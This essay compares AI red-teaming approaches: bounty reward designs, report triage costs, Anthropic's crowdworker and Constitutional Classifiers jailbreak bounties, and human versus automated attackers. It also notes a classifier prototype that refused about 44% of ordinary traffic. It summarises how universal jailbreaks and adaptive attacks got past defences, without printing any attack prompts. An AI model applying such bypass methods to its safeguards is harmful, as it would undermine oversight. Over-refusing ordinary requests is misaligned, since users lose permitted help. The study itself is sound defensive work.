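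To get around the problem, Sridhar and Ng used publicly reported data breaches, which might push companies to start a bounty, to predict the number of launches. They estimated a loss of about 0.15 reports per launch, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. That range includes no loss at all, but also a loss of nearly half a report per launch, which would be serious for a programme that receives four a month. Their data included private programmes, which have a steadier group of researchers and may lose fewer of them to new launches. Organisers therefore can't assume that the supply of testers will grow to match demand.

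### More rivals for one prize

Many red-teaming exercises are contests for prizes, so each entrant's chance of winning depends on the other entrants. Economists have studied this mainly through innovation contests. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) describes the basic arrangement, in which a company posts a problem and gives an award to whoever produces the best solution.

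A simple model shows how extra rivals affect effort. Suppose each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. An entrant who puts in effort worth x, against rivals whose combined effort is worth X, expects to gain Vx/(x + X) − x from a prize worth V. If all n entrants are alike, each does best by choosing:

x = V(n − 1)/n²

With a $1,000 prize, two entrants each put in $250 worth of effort, ten put in $90 each, and a hundred put in about $10 each. The total rises from $500 to $900 and then to $990. After the first few entrants, recruiting more hardly increases total effort, because everyone else puts in less.

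The case for a large contest therefore depends on how much entries vary. Suppose luck makes entries vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten entries will be about 15 points above the average, and the best of twenty about 19 points above it. Doubling the number of entrants improves the winning entry as long as the added competition lowers the average by less than about 3 points. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the gain is less than a point, and even a small drop in effort cancels it.

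In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found evidence from 9,661 software contests that extra competitors reduced everyone's incentive to work but made an exceptionally good solution more likely. The harm to incentives was smaller when it was less certain how to solve the problem. Finding a new way to break a well-defended AI model is highly uncertain, so it is a reasonable candidate for a large contest, unlike running known attacks against a weak model.

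These contests needed only one excellent solution, similar to red-teaming before a release, where finding one serious failure is enough. An organiser who wants to find many distinct flaws can pay for each one separately. Each success then removes only one of the available rewards, so an extra rival should discourage the other testers less.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* adapts contest theory to bug bounties. In its model, a company and outside hackers search for one vulnerability, and some hackers might exploit it instead of reporting it. More participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company, which should sometimes lower the reward as their number grows. But the model assumes that submitting a report and fixing the flaw cost nothing, so it leaves out what has become the main difficulty with large programmes.

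### A bounty that grows with the number of testers

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which OpenAI tried a different reward design. OpenAI had trained a version of its GPT-5-Mini model to handle conflicting instructions better. For example, if a developer tells the model to keep a number secret and a user asks for it, the model should obey the developer. The testers tried to make the model obey the wrong instruction.

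The 127 testers worked remotely from across the United States. Their education ranged from a high school diploma to a doctorate. Each tester received ten assignments, all with different types of task. An assignment combined one of 19 types of task with one of three systems. The systems were the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a monitor that checked its answers.

On top of base pay, OpenAI offered a bounty on each combination, worth $30 for every tester assigned to it. The testers who succeeded on that combination split the bounty equally. Most combinations had 17 testers, so the usual bounty was $510. One successful tester would receive all of it, while six would receive $85 each.

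Guo and colleagues give two reasons for splitting the bounty among winners. It encourages people to try hard on difficult tasks, where fewer winners share the bounty, and it discourages them from telling one another what worked, because each additional winner reduces everyone's share. Shared attacks would have made individual testers look more capable than they were.

The design also keeps the average payment the same however many people take part, because each extra tester adds $30 to the total. With a fixed prize pool, each extra entrant lowers the average. The organiser doesn't have to judge the difficulty of each task in advance, because the payment per success adjusts automatically. The last column below shows an estimate of that payment, which is $30 divided by the success rate.

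| System | Assignments | Average attempts | Testers who succeeded | Success per attempt | Approximate payment per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% | $83 |
| Retrained model | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% | $256 |
| Retrained model with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% | $423 |

Guo and colleagues interpret the higher number of attempts on the retrained model as greater effort. That may be right, but people presumably stop once they succeed, so a harder target would produce more attempts even without a bounty. Although the system with the monitor was harder to break and paid more per success, testers made fewer attempts on it than on the system without one, perhaps because some gave up. Everyone worked under the same reward rule, so we can't tell from the exercise how much the bounty affected effort.

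This bounty suits an organiser who wants to know how often a capable person can break a system. It is less suited to finding as many distinct flaws as possible, because it also pays for duplicates.

### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

Curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, received 520 reports through its bug bounty over six years, according to a count that project leader Daniel Stenberg posted in spring 2025. The team had confirmed 78 as vulnerabilities, classed 104 as ordinary bugs and marked 11 as "AI slop".

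According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), the curl team was receiving three or four reports a week by September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers shared the work. Assessing a report could take from hours to several days and usually involved more than one of them.

The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities then fell from over 15% to under 5% by January 2026, according to the Russian-language news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The team had to check about seven reports to find each vulnerability at 15%, and 20 at 5%. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February.

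| Reports to curl | Volume | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520 in total | 15% |
| January 2026 | Not stated | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026, without a bounty | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One automated scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

Ending the bounty appeared to greatly improve the quality of reports but not to reduce their number. In April, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that junk reports were no longer a problem, but that reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. Stenberg also asked other projects informally, and people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many others had noticed the same trend. These projects had not all ended a bounty at the same time, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. The continued rise in volume also shows that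 many people will submit reports without being paid.

Better reports did not reduce the work. Stenberg notes in slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that they take longer to assess. An obviously false claim is quick to reject, but when a claim is detailed and technically correct, somebody has to work out whether the bug threatens security. The project had already refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to give its team a rest, and asked researchers to keep their findings until August.

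By late October, about ten reports a day were arriving, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each one took only four hours to assess, the team would need five people working full time on assessment alone.

Google had a similar problem with its open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programmes in Wang and colleagues' study. That October, the company stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that many were invalid. BriefTea reported that the pause would last until the end of the year, with an update to follow in early 2027 (*Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*).

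Valid reports can also overwhelm a programme. The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne helps run, stopped paying rewards because AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Node.js, a widely used platform for web applications, kept accepting reports but could no longer pay for them. More testers or a better search wouldn't make the software safer until somebody had time to fix the flaws.

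### What each valid finding costs to check

If checking a report costs c and a share v of reports are valid, the organiser spends c/v on checking for each valid report. Duplicates raise the cost further. With D distinct flaws from M valid reports, the checking cost per distinct flaw is:

(c/v) × (M/D)

Both parts of this formula tend to rise with headcount. The table uses the earlier example of a model with 100 flaws, half of them rare, where each tester submits 4.35 valid reports on average. It assumes each report costs $100 to check and that the share of reports that are valid falls from 50% to 15% as the organiser recruits from a wider pool. These percentages are invented, though the lowest matches curl's record.

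| Testers | Valid share | All reports | Distinct flaws | Checking cost per flaw | Checking cost per additional flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 87 | 21.7 | $400 | |
| 20 | 40% | 218 | 31.2 | $700 | $1,380 |
| 40 | 25% | 696 | 43.8 | $1,590 | $3,770 |
| 80 | 15% | 2,320 | 57.2 | $4,060 | $12,160 |

The average cost per flaw rises tenfold as the number of testers grows from 10 to 80. Duplicates triple it, and falling validity multiplies it by a further 3.3. The cost of each additional flaw rises even faster, so an organiser who looks only at the average would recruit too many testers. Going from 40 to 80 testers adds about 13 flaws and more than $160,000 in checking costs. If validity stayed at 50%, the same 13 flaws would add about $35,000.

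Large groups can still be a good investment. A single serious flaw may well be worth $12,000, and the calculation changes completely if a program can check reports for a few cents. But the cost of recruiting depends heavily on the rules for entering and submitting.

### Ways to keep checking affordable

Limiting entry to invited researchers is the most direct way to reduce invalid reports. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes on HackerOne attracted 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but roughly ten times as many invalid reports, or nearly three times as many per researcher on average. In one of their comparisons, public programmes received about one more valid report a month than private ones. If a private programme received four valid and four invalid reports a month, opening it to everyone might bring in one more valid report and 36 more invalid ones.

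Invitation-only programmes exclude people who have not yet attracted attention, and might never have invited the productive newcomers who joined Google's programme in 2024. An organiser could still find such newcomers by running a small public programme and inviting its best participants into a private one, although somebody would have to check the public reports.

A deposit makes people consider how likely they are to be right. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and writing it takes effort worth $40. Without a deposit, submitting is worthwhile if the report has at least an 8% chance of being valid. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $1, even a 0.2% chance is enough, which helps explain the flood of reports. A deposit of about $42, returned only if the report is valid, would bring the threshold back to 8%.

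This arithmetic assumes that people can judge their own chances, and inexperienced testers with an AI tool often can't. Even a small deposit might also put off good researchers with little money. Sridhar and Ng report that 27% of HackerOne's researchers were full-time students. An organiser should be especially careful about keeping deposits for duplicates, since the tester can't know what others have already reported. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* warns that charging for duplicate reports can reduce a company's return from its bounty.

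Reputation limits restrict how much an unproven person can submit. In October 2026, curl's maintainers adopted a simpler rule that allows each contributor only two open code proposals at a time, whatever their record. A similar limit on red-teaming reports would force people to choose their best findings. If the limit rose with each valid report, skilled newcomers could soon submit freely. But anyone can get around it by opening several accounts unless the organiser checks identities.

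Requiring a reproducer, a file or set of steps that lets the organiser trigger the flaw, is a good way to screen out reports of flaws that don't exist. In March 2026, Google began asking for proof such as an automated reproduction or an accepted fix for certain kinds of report. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presents this as a ban on AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quotes, Google asks only for better proof. Google still had to suspend part of the programme seven months later, so the rule was not enough on its own.

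A reproducer can prove that something goes wrong, but somebody still has to decide whether it matters. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, all with reproducers. The maintainers agreed that 41 were real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities. The other 36 were ordinary bugs, which made up 80% of the claims, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year. Some of the gap arose because curl chose to apply a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

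Curl's maintainers have also tried sharing that decision with the public. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Public reporting could spread the work widely, but it also shows attackers the flaws before they are fixed. An AI company would probably accept that risk only for minor failures.

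Automated triage could save the most, particularly for AI models. Guo and colleagues wrote a small program for each task that checked whether an attack had succeeded, so they could score about 34,000 attempts without anyone reading each one. To do this, they left out tasks that a program could not score objectively, including attempts to get harmful content from a model. An organiser who relies on automatic checking may therefore have to exclude some of the failures that matter most, or pay people to judge them separately.

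## Specialists, crowds and automated attackers compared

Pay and entry rules determine who takes part as well as how many. An organiser with money for more testing could hire more members of the public, a few specialists, or people who have experienced the harm in question, or could use a language model that attacks continuously. These attackers can find such different problems that the choice between them may matter more than their number.

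### A few crowdworkers did most of the work

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to its models and get them to behave badly, and the workers made 38,961 attacks in total. Most came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations.

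About 50 of the testers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, compared with about 28 each for everyone else. Participation in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was just as uneven three years later, so a study that reports several hundred testers can easily have received most of its attacks from a few dozen of them.

Workers who make many attacks are not necessarily good at making them. Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's effectiveness from an automated score of how harmful the model's worst reply was, and found that some workers were much more effective than others. The organisers assigned the models at random, so workers could not look effective just by choosing weak targets. But the pay rewarded speed, and some workers repeatedly filled in one template with different words. Hiring more workers on the same terms would probably have produced more of these repetitive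 attacks.

The ranking of workers is less reliable than it looks, because people disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, agreement among them and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. It was 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The automated score was trained on the workers' choices of which replies were more harmful, so someone who found a harm that most workers didn't recognise could have received a poor score.

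The crowd also missed some successful types of attack that Anthropic's own staff found in informal testing. None of the crowd's 38,961 attacks targeted the models' ability to write code, although the models' training data included some code. The first gap is a reason to choose testers carefully. The second has as much to do with the protocol, because Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions but wanted to leave people free to be creative.

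### Thousands of hours against one safeguard

Testers in Anthropic's later exercises had a much harder task. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Their target was Claude protected by Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

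*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first exercise, a two-month private bounty run through HackerOne. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% range 3,242 to 7,417).

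An answer to one of the ten questions counted if it earned at least half the marks of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. None of the 113 reports answered all ten, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports.

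Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour, the rate it had paid a small group of crowdworkers in 2022. This time, though, it got experienced red-teamers as well as newcomers. Participants presumably earned nothing for many of their hours.

Even these testers didn't really beat the safeguard. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the marking, for instance with very long answers that scored well without being much use. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model, which was still useful to find.

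In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had used a universal jailbreak, and that another was a borderline case. The four shared $55,000.

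The public demo had nearly twice as many participants as the bounty, and they found a universal jailbreak in fewer hours. The larger headcount could explain this, but so could any of several other differences. The demo had fewer questions on a narrower subject, and its system was presumably less strict. An automated grader also told demo participants whether an answer had passed, while most people in the bounty got feedback once and then a single retry.

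The demo gives a rough idea of how rare the necessary skill is. Four of the 339 participants succeeded, or about 1.2%. If that rate held elsewhere, an organiser who didn't already know whom to hire and recruited at random would need about 190 testers for a 90% chance of including one who could answer all eight questions, and about 780 for one who could do it with a universal jailbreak. The second number is based on a single success, so it could be far off. Both are probably too low, because Anthropic gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, and others may have tried and failed.

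### Twenty-one serious breaks in 1.7 million attempts

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using further bounties with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a break as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the normal detail, and as a universal jailbreak only if it got answers to all eight.

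| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One check on request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The counts in the table are very small, so the apparent steady improvement may be due to chance. If the production version were as easy to break as the one before it, we would expect 1.7 breaks in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of seeing one or none. Even if it were as weak as the first system, the chance of seeing one or none would be 12%. With breaks this rare, the result can depend on whether one person took part.

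The only high-risk break in the production version took its finder 30 hours. All participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. They averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or one every half-minute, so some of them were probably using scripts, which means the bounties didn't test only people working by hand.

The protocol also changed for the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers practice questions with marking schemes, stopped counting their attempts against a limited allowance, and moved reward money from partial successes to universal ones. They found that the practice material improved the submissions. These changes may have made the newer systems look weaker than they were, or the lower pay for partial successes may have led testers to report fewer of them.

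The third system in the table is the best evidence that the choice of attacker matters more than the number of attempts. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

But that result doesn't separate skill from tools or time. The paper doesn't give the number of experts, how long they worked or what they cost. It includes thanks to the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, but doesn't link any of them to these jailbreaks. If the experts spent ten times as long as the best bounty hunter, participants in a longer or better-paid bounty might have found the same jailbreaks.

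### What life experience adds

People can also gain expertise by suffering the harm being tested for. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 South Koreans for their experience of prejudice against people from regional universities. In 45-minute sessions, the participants made 82 attempts to get biased replies from language models. They judged 52 of these attempts (63%) successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

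Participants drew much of their material from their own lives. One, a private tutor, had learned that parents in a certain area wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and turned this into a scenario. Others said they took their own discomfort at a reply as a sign to press further.

They also noticed subtler kinds of bias. Of the 139 instances of harmful behaviour that participants marked in the replies, 35 took the inferiority of regional graduates for granted without stating it, which was the most common kind. Another 27 described discrimination as a fact of life. An outsider, or an automated judge looking for insults, could easily have missed these.

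Nobody from outside the group did the same task, so the 63% can't be compared with an outsider result. Participants had attack templates and chose which model to attack, and outsiders with the same templates might have done just as well. Participants' measured sensitivity to bias correlated at 0.49 with their number of successes, but they judged their own attempts, so the more sensitive ones may have attacked better or just used a lower standard for success.

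As in the *STAR* exercise, the benefit may come more from judging than from attacking. Testing this would require insiders and outsiders to attack the same model with the same templates, and then each group to judge all the replies without knowing who had prompted them.

This kind of tester also needs care that budgets tend to leave out. Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Kim and colleagues had already turned away seven volunteers whom the task might have harmed. They paid participants $38 for a visit of two hours or more and provided monitoring by people trained in counselling, a break for meditation and a debriefing. They doubt that such hands-on care would work at industrial scale, so an organiser who wanted 500 testers like these would first have to find a way to provide it.

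### People and machines on the same targets

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an unusually direct comparison of human and automated attackers. For some of these defences, they ran a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. They also ran an automated search in which a language model kept revising its attacks based on how well earlier ones had worked. The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common.

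| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All human participants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The first row compares a crowd with a single run of the search on each scenario, which contributes to people's large lead over the machine. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and one success by anyone counted for all of them. If each new run of the search had an independent 69% chance of success, two runs would break 90% of the scenarios and three would break 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because a scenario that one run fails to break is probably harder than average. Still, Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and believe that several runs would help significantly.

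The best individual outscored the search by only about two scenarios, and the search outscored the other two people who attempted every scenario. None of these individual scores is very reliable, because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

People supposedly broke every scenario, but Nasr and colleagues list human success rates of 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence. Rounding could explain this if there was one success in several thousand tries. Another possible reason is that the contest required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the main comparison counted only the attacker's.

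People needed fewer attempts, and the best participant used as few as 50 queries. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, so an organiser with queries to spare would do better to start new runs than to extend old ones. Much the same reasoning supports adding a new tester when the existing one has stopped finding new problems.

The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and language models have become much more capable since 2025. A current model might well beat the best person in that contest, but it is less clear whether one run would match the whole crowd.

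Adapting to the defence seems to help an attacker more than being human does. A ready-made attack that didn't adapt broke none of the scenarios in the human contest. Reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences in their own tests, but attacks that adapted succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Anthropic had a similar experience. Sharma and colleagues tested an improved set of classifiers on thousands of automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons. The classifiers blocked over 95% of them, and no single way of transforming the questions got answers to all ten, which the researchers took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. Participants in the public demo then found a universal jailbreak within a week. The demo's system and questions may have differed from those in the automated test, but the result on a fixed list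 of attacks was too reassuring.

### What the same money buys

People do better than automated attackers when both make the same number of attempts, but automated attackers can do better when both have the same budget. *AMT-X* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made 42 attacks on six models for a total of $2.80, or just under seven cents each. Only 31% of that went on the attacking model. The rest went on running the models under attack, which an organiser also has to pay for when using human testers.

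At 2022 rates, Anthropic's crowdworkers cost between $1.50 and $1.90 per conversation, roughly 25 times the *AMT-X* price per attack. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes, which would pay for about 300,000 attacks at the *AMT-X* price, or more than 10,000 for each of the 29 scenarios. Their own search used a more expensive model, so the same money would have bought fewer attacks, but it would surely have paid for more than one run.

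These prices cover only the use of the models, not the work of the people who build the attacker and check its results. They also come from targets that were broken quickly, as the successful attacks in *AMT-X* took a median of two turns of conversation. It took 198,000 attempts to produce one high-risk break in Anthropic's production version. If each automated attack were as good as a bounty hunter's attempt, that many would cost about $13,000 at seven cents each, less than half the top bounty. Nobody has established that they are as good against a target that hard.

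Automation also saves time. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that turns an organiser's plain-language goals into attacks. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model and succeeded about 85% of the time. The platform's developers wrote the paper, and they say the usual approach takes weeks.

The saving is believable, but the success rate is a poor measure of coverage. The 674 attacks used three attack types and five ways of altering the text, applied to 68 goals, so a large share of them repeat the same few ideas with different goals. The 85% success rate also suggests that Llama Scout was easy to break, and a small human team would probably have found many flaws in it too.

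### Whether copies can replace a crowd

An organiser might reasonably stop recruiting people if a machine can attack for a few cents. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) favours combining machines with human oversight, but it also makes much of the case for automation. It argues that human testing is slow, costly and inconsistent, and overlooks some lines of attack, while automated testing can run continuously. Automation would also spare people the kind of distress that Kim and colleagues recorded.

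HackerOne's chief executive takes the other side in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026). Sprague accepts that AI finds known kinds of flaw quickly and cheaply, but argues that everyone who relies on the same few models will miss the same things, and that capable attackers look for those gaps. "Run one a hundred times and you get variations of one kind," Sprague writes, whereas thousands of independent researchers start from different places.

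Sprague, whose company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, points out that researchers earned more than $47 million through the platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. This shows that companies still pay people, but not that people find what models can't, because many researchers now use models and may be earning more as a result.

The same article reports that HackerOne has changed its triage to read reports sooner from people with a record of valid, original findings, while everyone else waits longer. This counts against relying on headcount, because even a company that sells access to a crowd has decided that it matters a great deal who is in it.

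Some independent evidence supports the idea of shared blind spots. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same deliberately weak computer system. The most reliable model, Gemini Flash-Lite, fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. At that rate, two copies would succeed at least once 98% of the time, and a third would add very little. But the model never reused login details in these runs, so it may miss attacks that depend on combining information from different services. If it never does this, running more copies would not help find those attacks.

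Nasr and colleagues likewise saw, at a glance, no completely new strategies among the wide range their search tried. Chouldechova and colleagues also hold that manual testing remains critical for finding new kinds of attack, though they offer this as background and don't test it. Most human testers don't invent new strategies either. A fair test would measure how often a large crowd produces one, and whether a machine with the same budget would too.

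Anthropic's work on defences offers an indirect hint about mixing different kinds of red-teamers. Cunningham and colleagues compared two language-model classifiers with a probe, a much simpler detector that reads Claude's internal activity. The two classifiers tended to agree with each other more than with the probe, even though all three were trained on the same data.

In their tests, pairing the probe with one language model also stopped more attacks than pairing the two language models, and cost less. These systems were defenders, but attackers built in similar ways probably also overlap in what they find, much as testers who share a tool do.

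There is little direct evidence on mixed attackers. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compared one automated attacker running for three minutes with groups of three running for one minute each.

| Automated attacker | Reported findings | Real attacks | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimised attacker | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| One simple attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three simple attackers, same settings | 7 | 3 | 2 |
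| Three simple attackers, different strategies | 16 | 2 | 2 |

The optimised attacker found the most real attacks, but they were all of one type. Both groups of simple attackers found fewer attacks, but of two types. The three attackers with the same settings did as well as the three with different strategies, so the second type may have come from starting afresh three times rather than from varying the strategy. The whole table contains only ten real attacks, so chance could explain most of these differences. The study also varied the strategies but not the underlying models, so it can't show whether a second company's model would find attacks that the first one misses.

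The mixed group's results also needed more checking, with eight findings to read for each real attack, compared with about five from the optimised attacker and just over two from the group with the same settings. Giving copies of one model different instructions may be an easier way to spread out their search, since Feffer and colleagues found that instructions alone can change how often an automated attacker succeeds. But if the model never tries a certain kind of attack whatever its instructions, the organiser will need a different model or a person.
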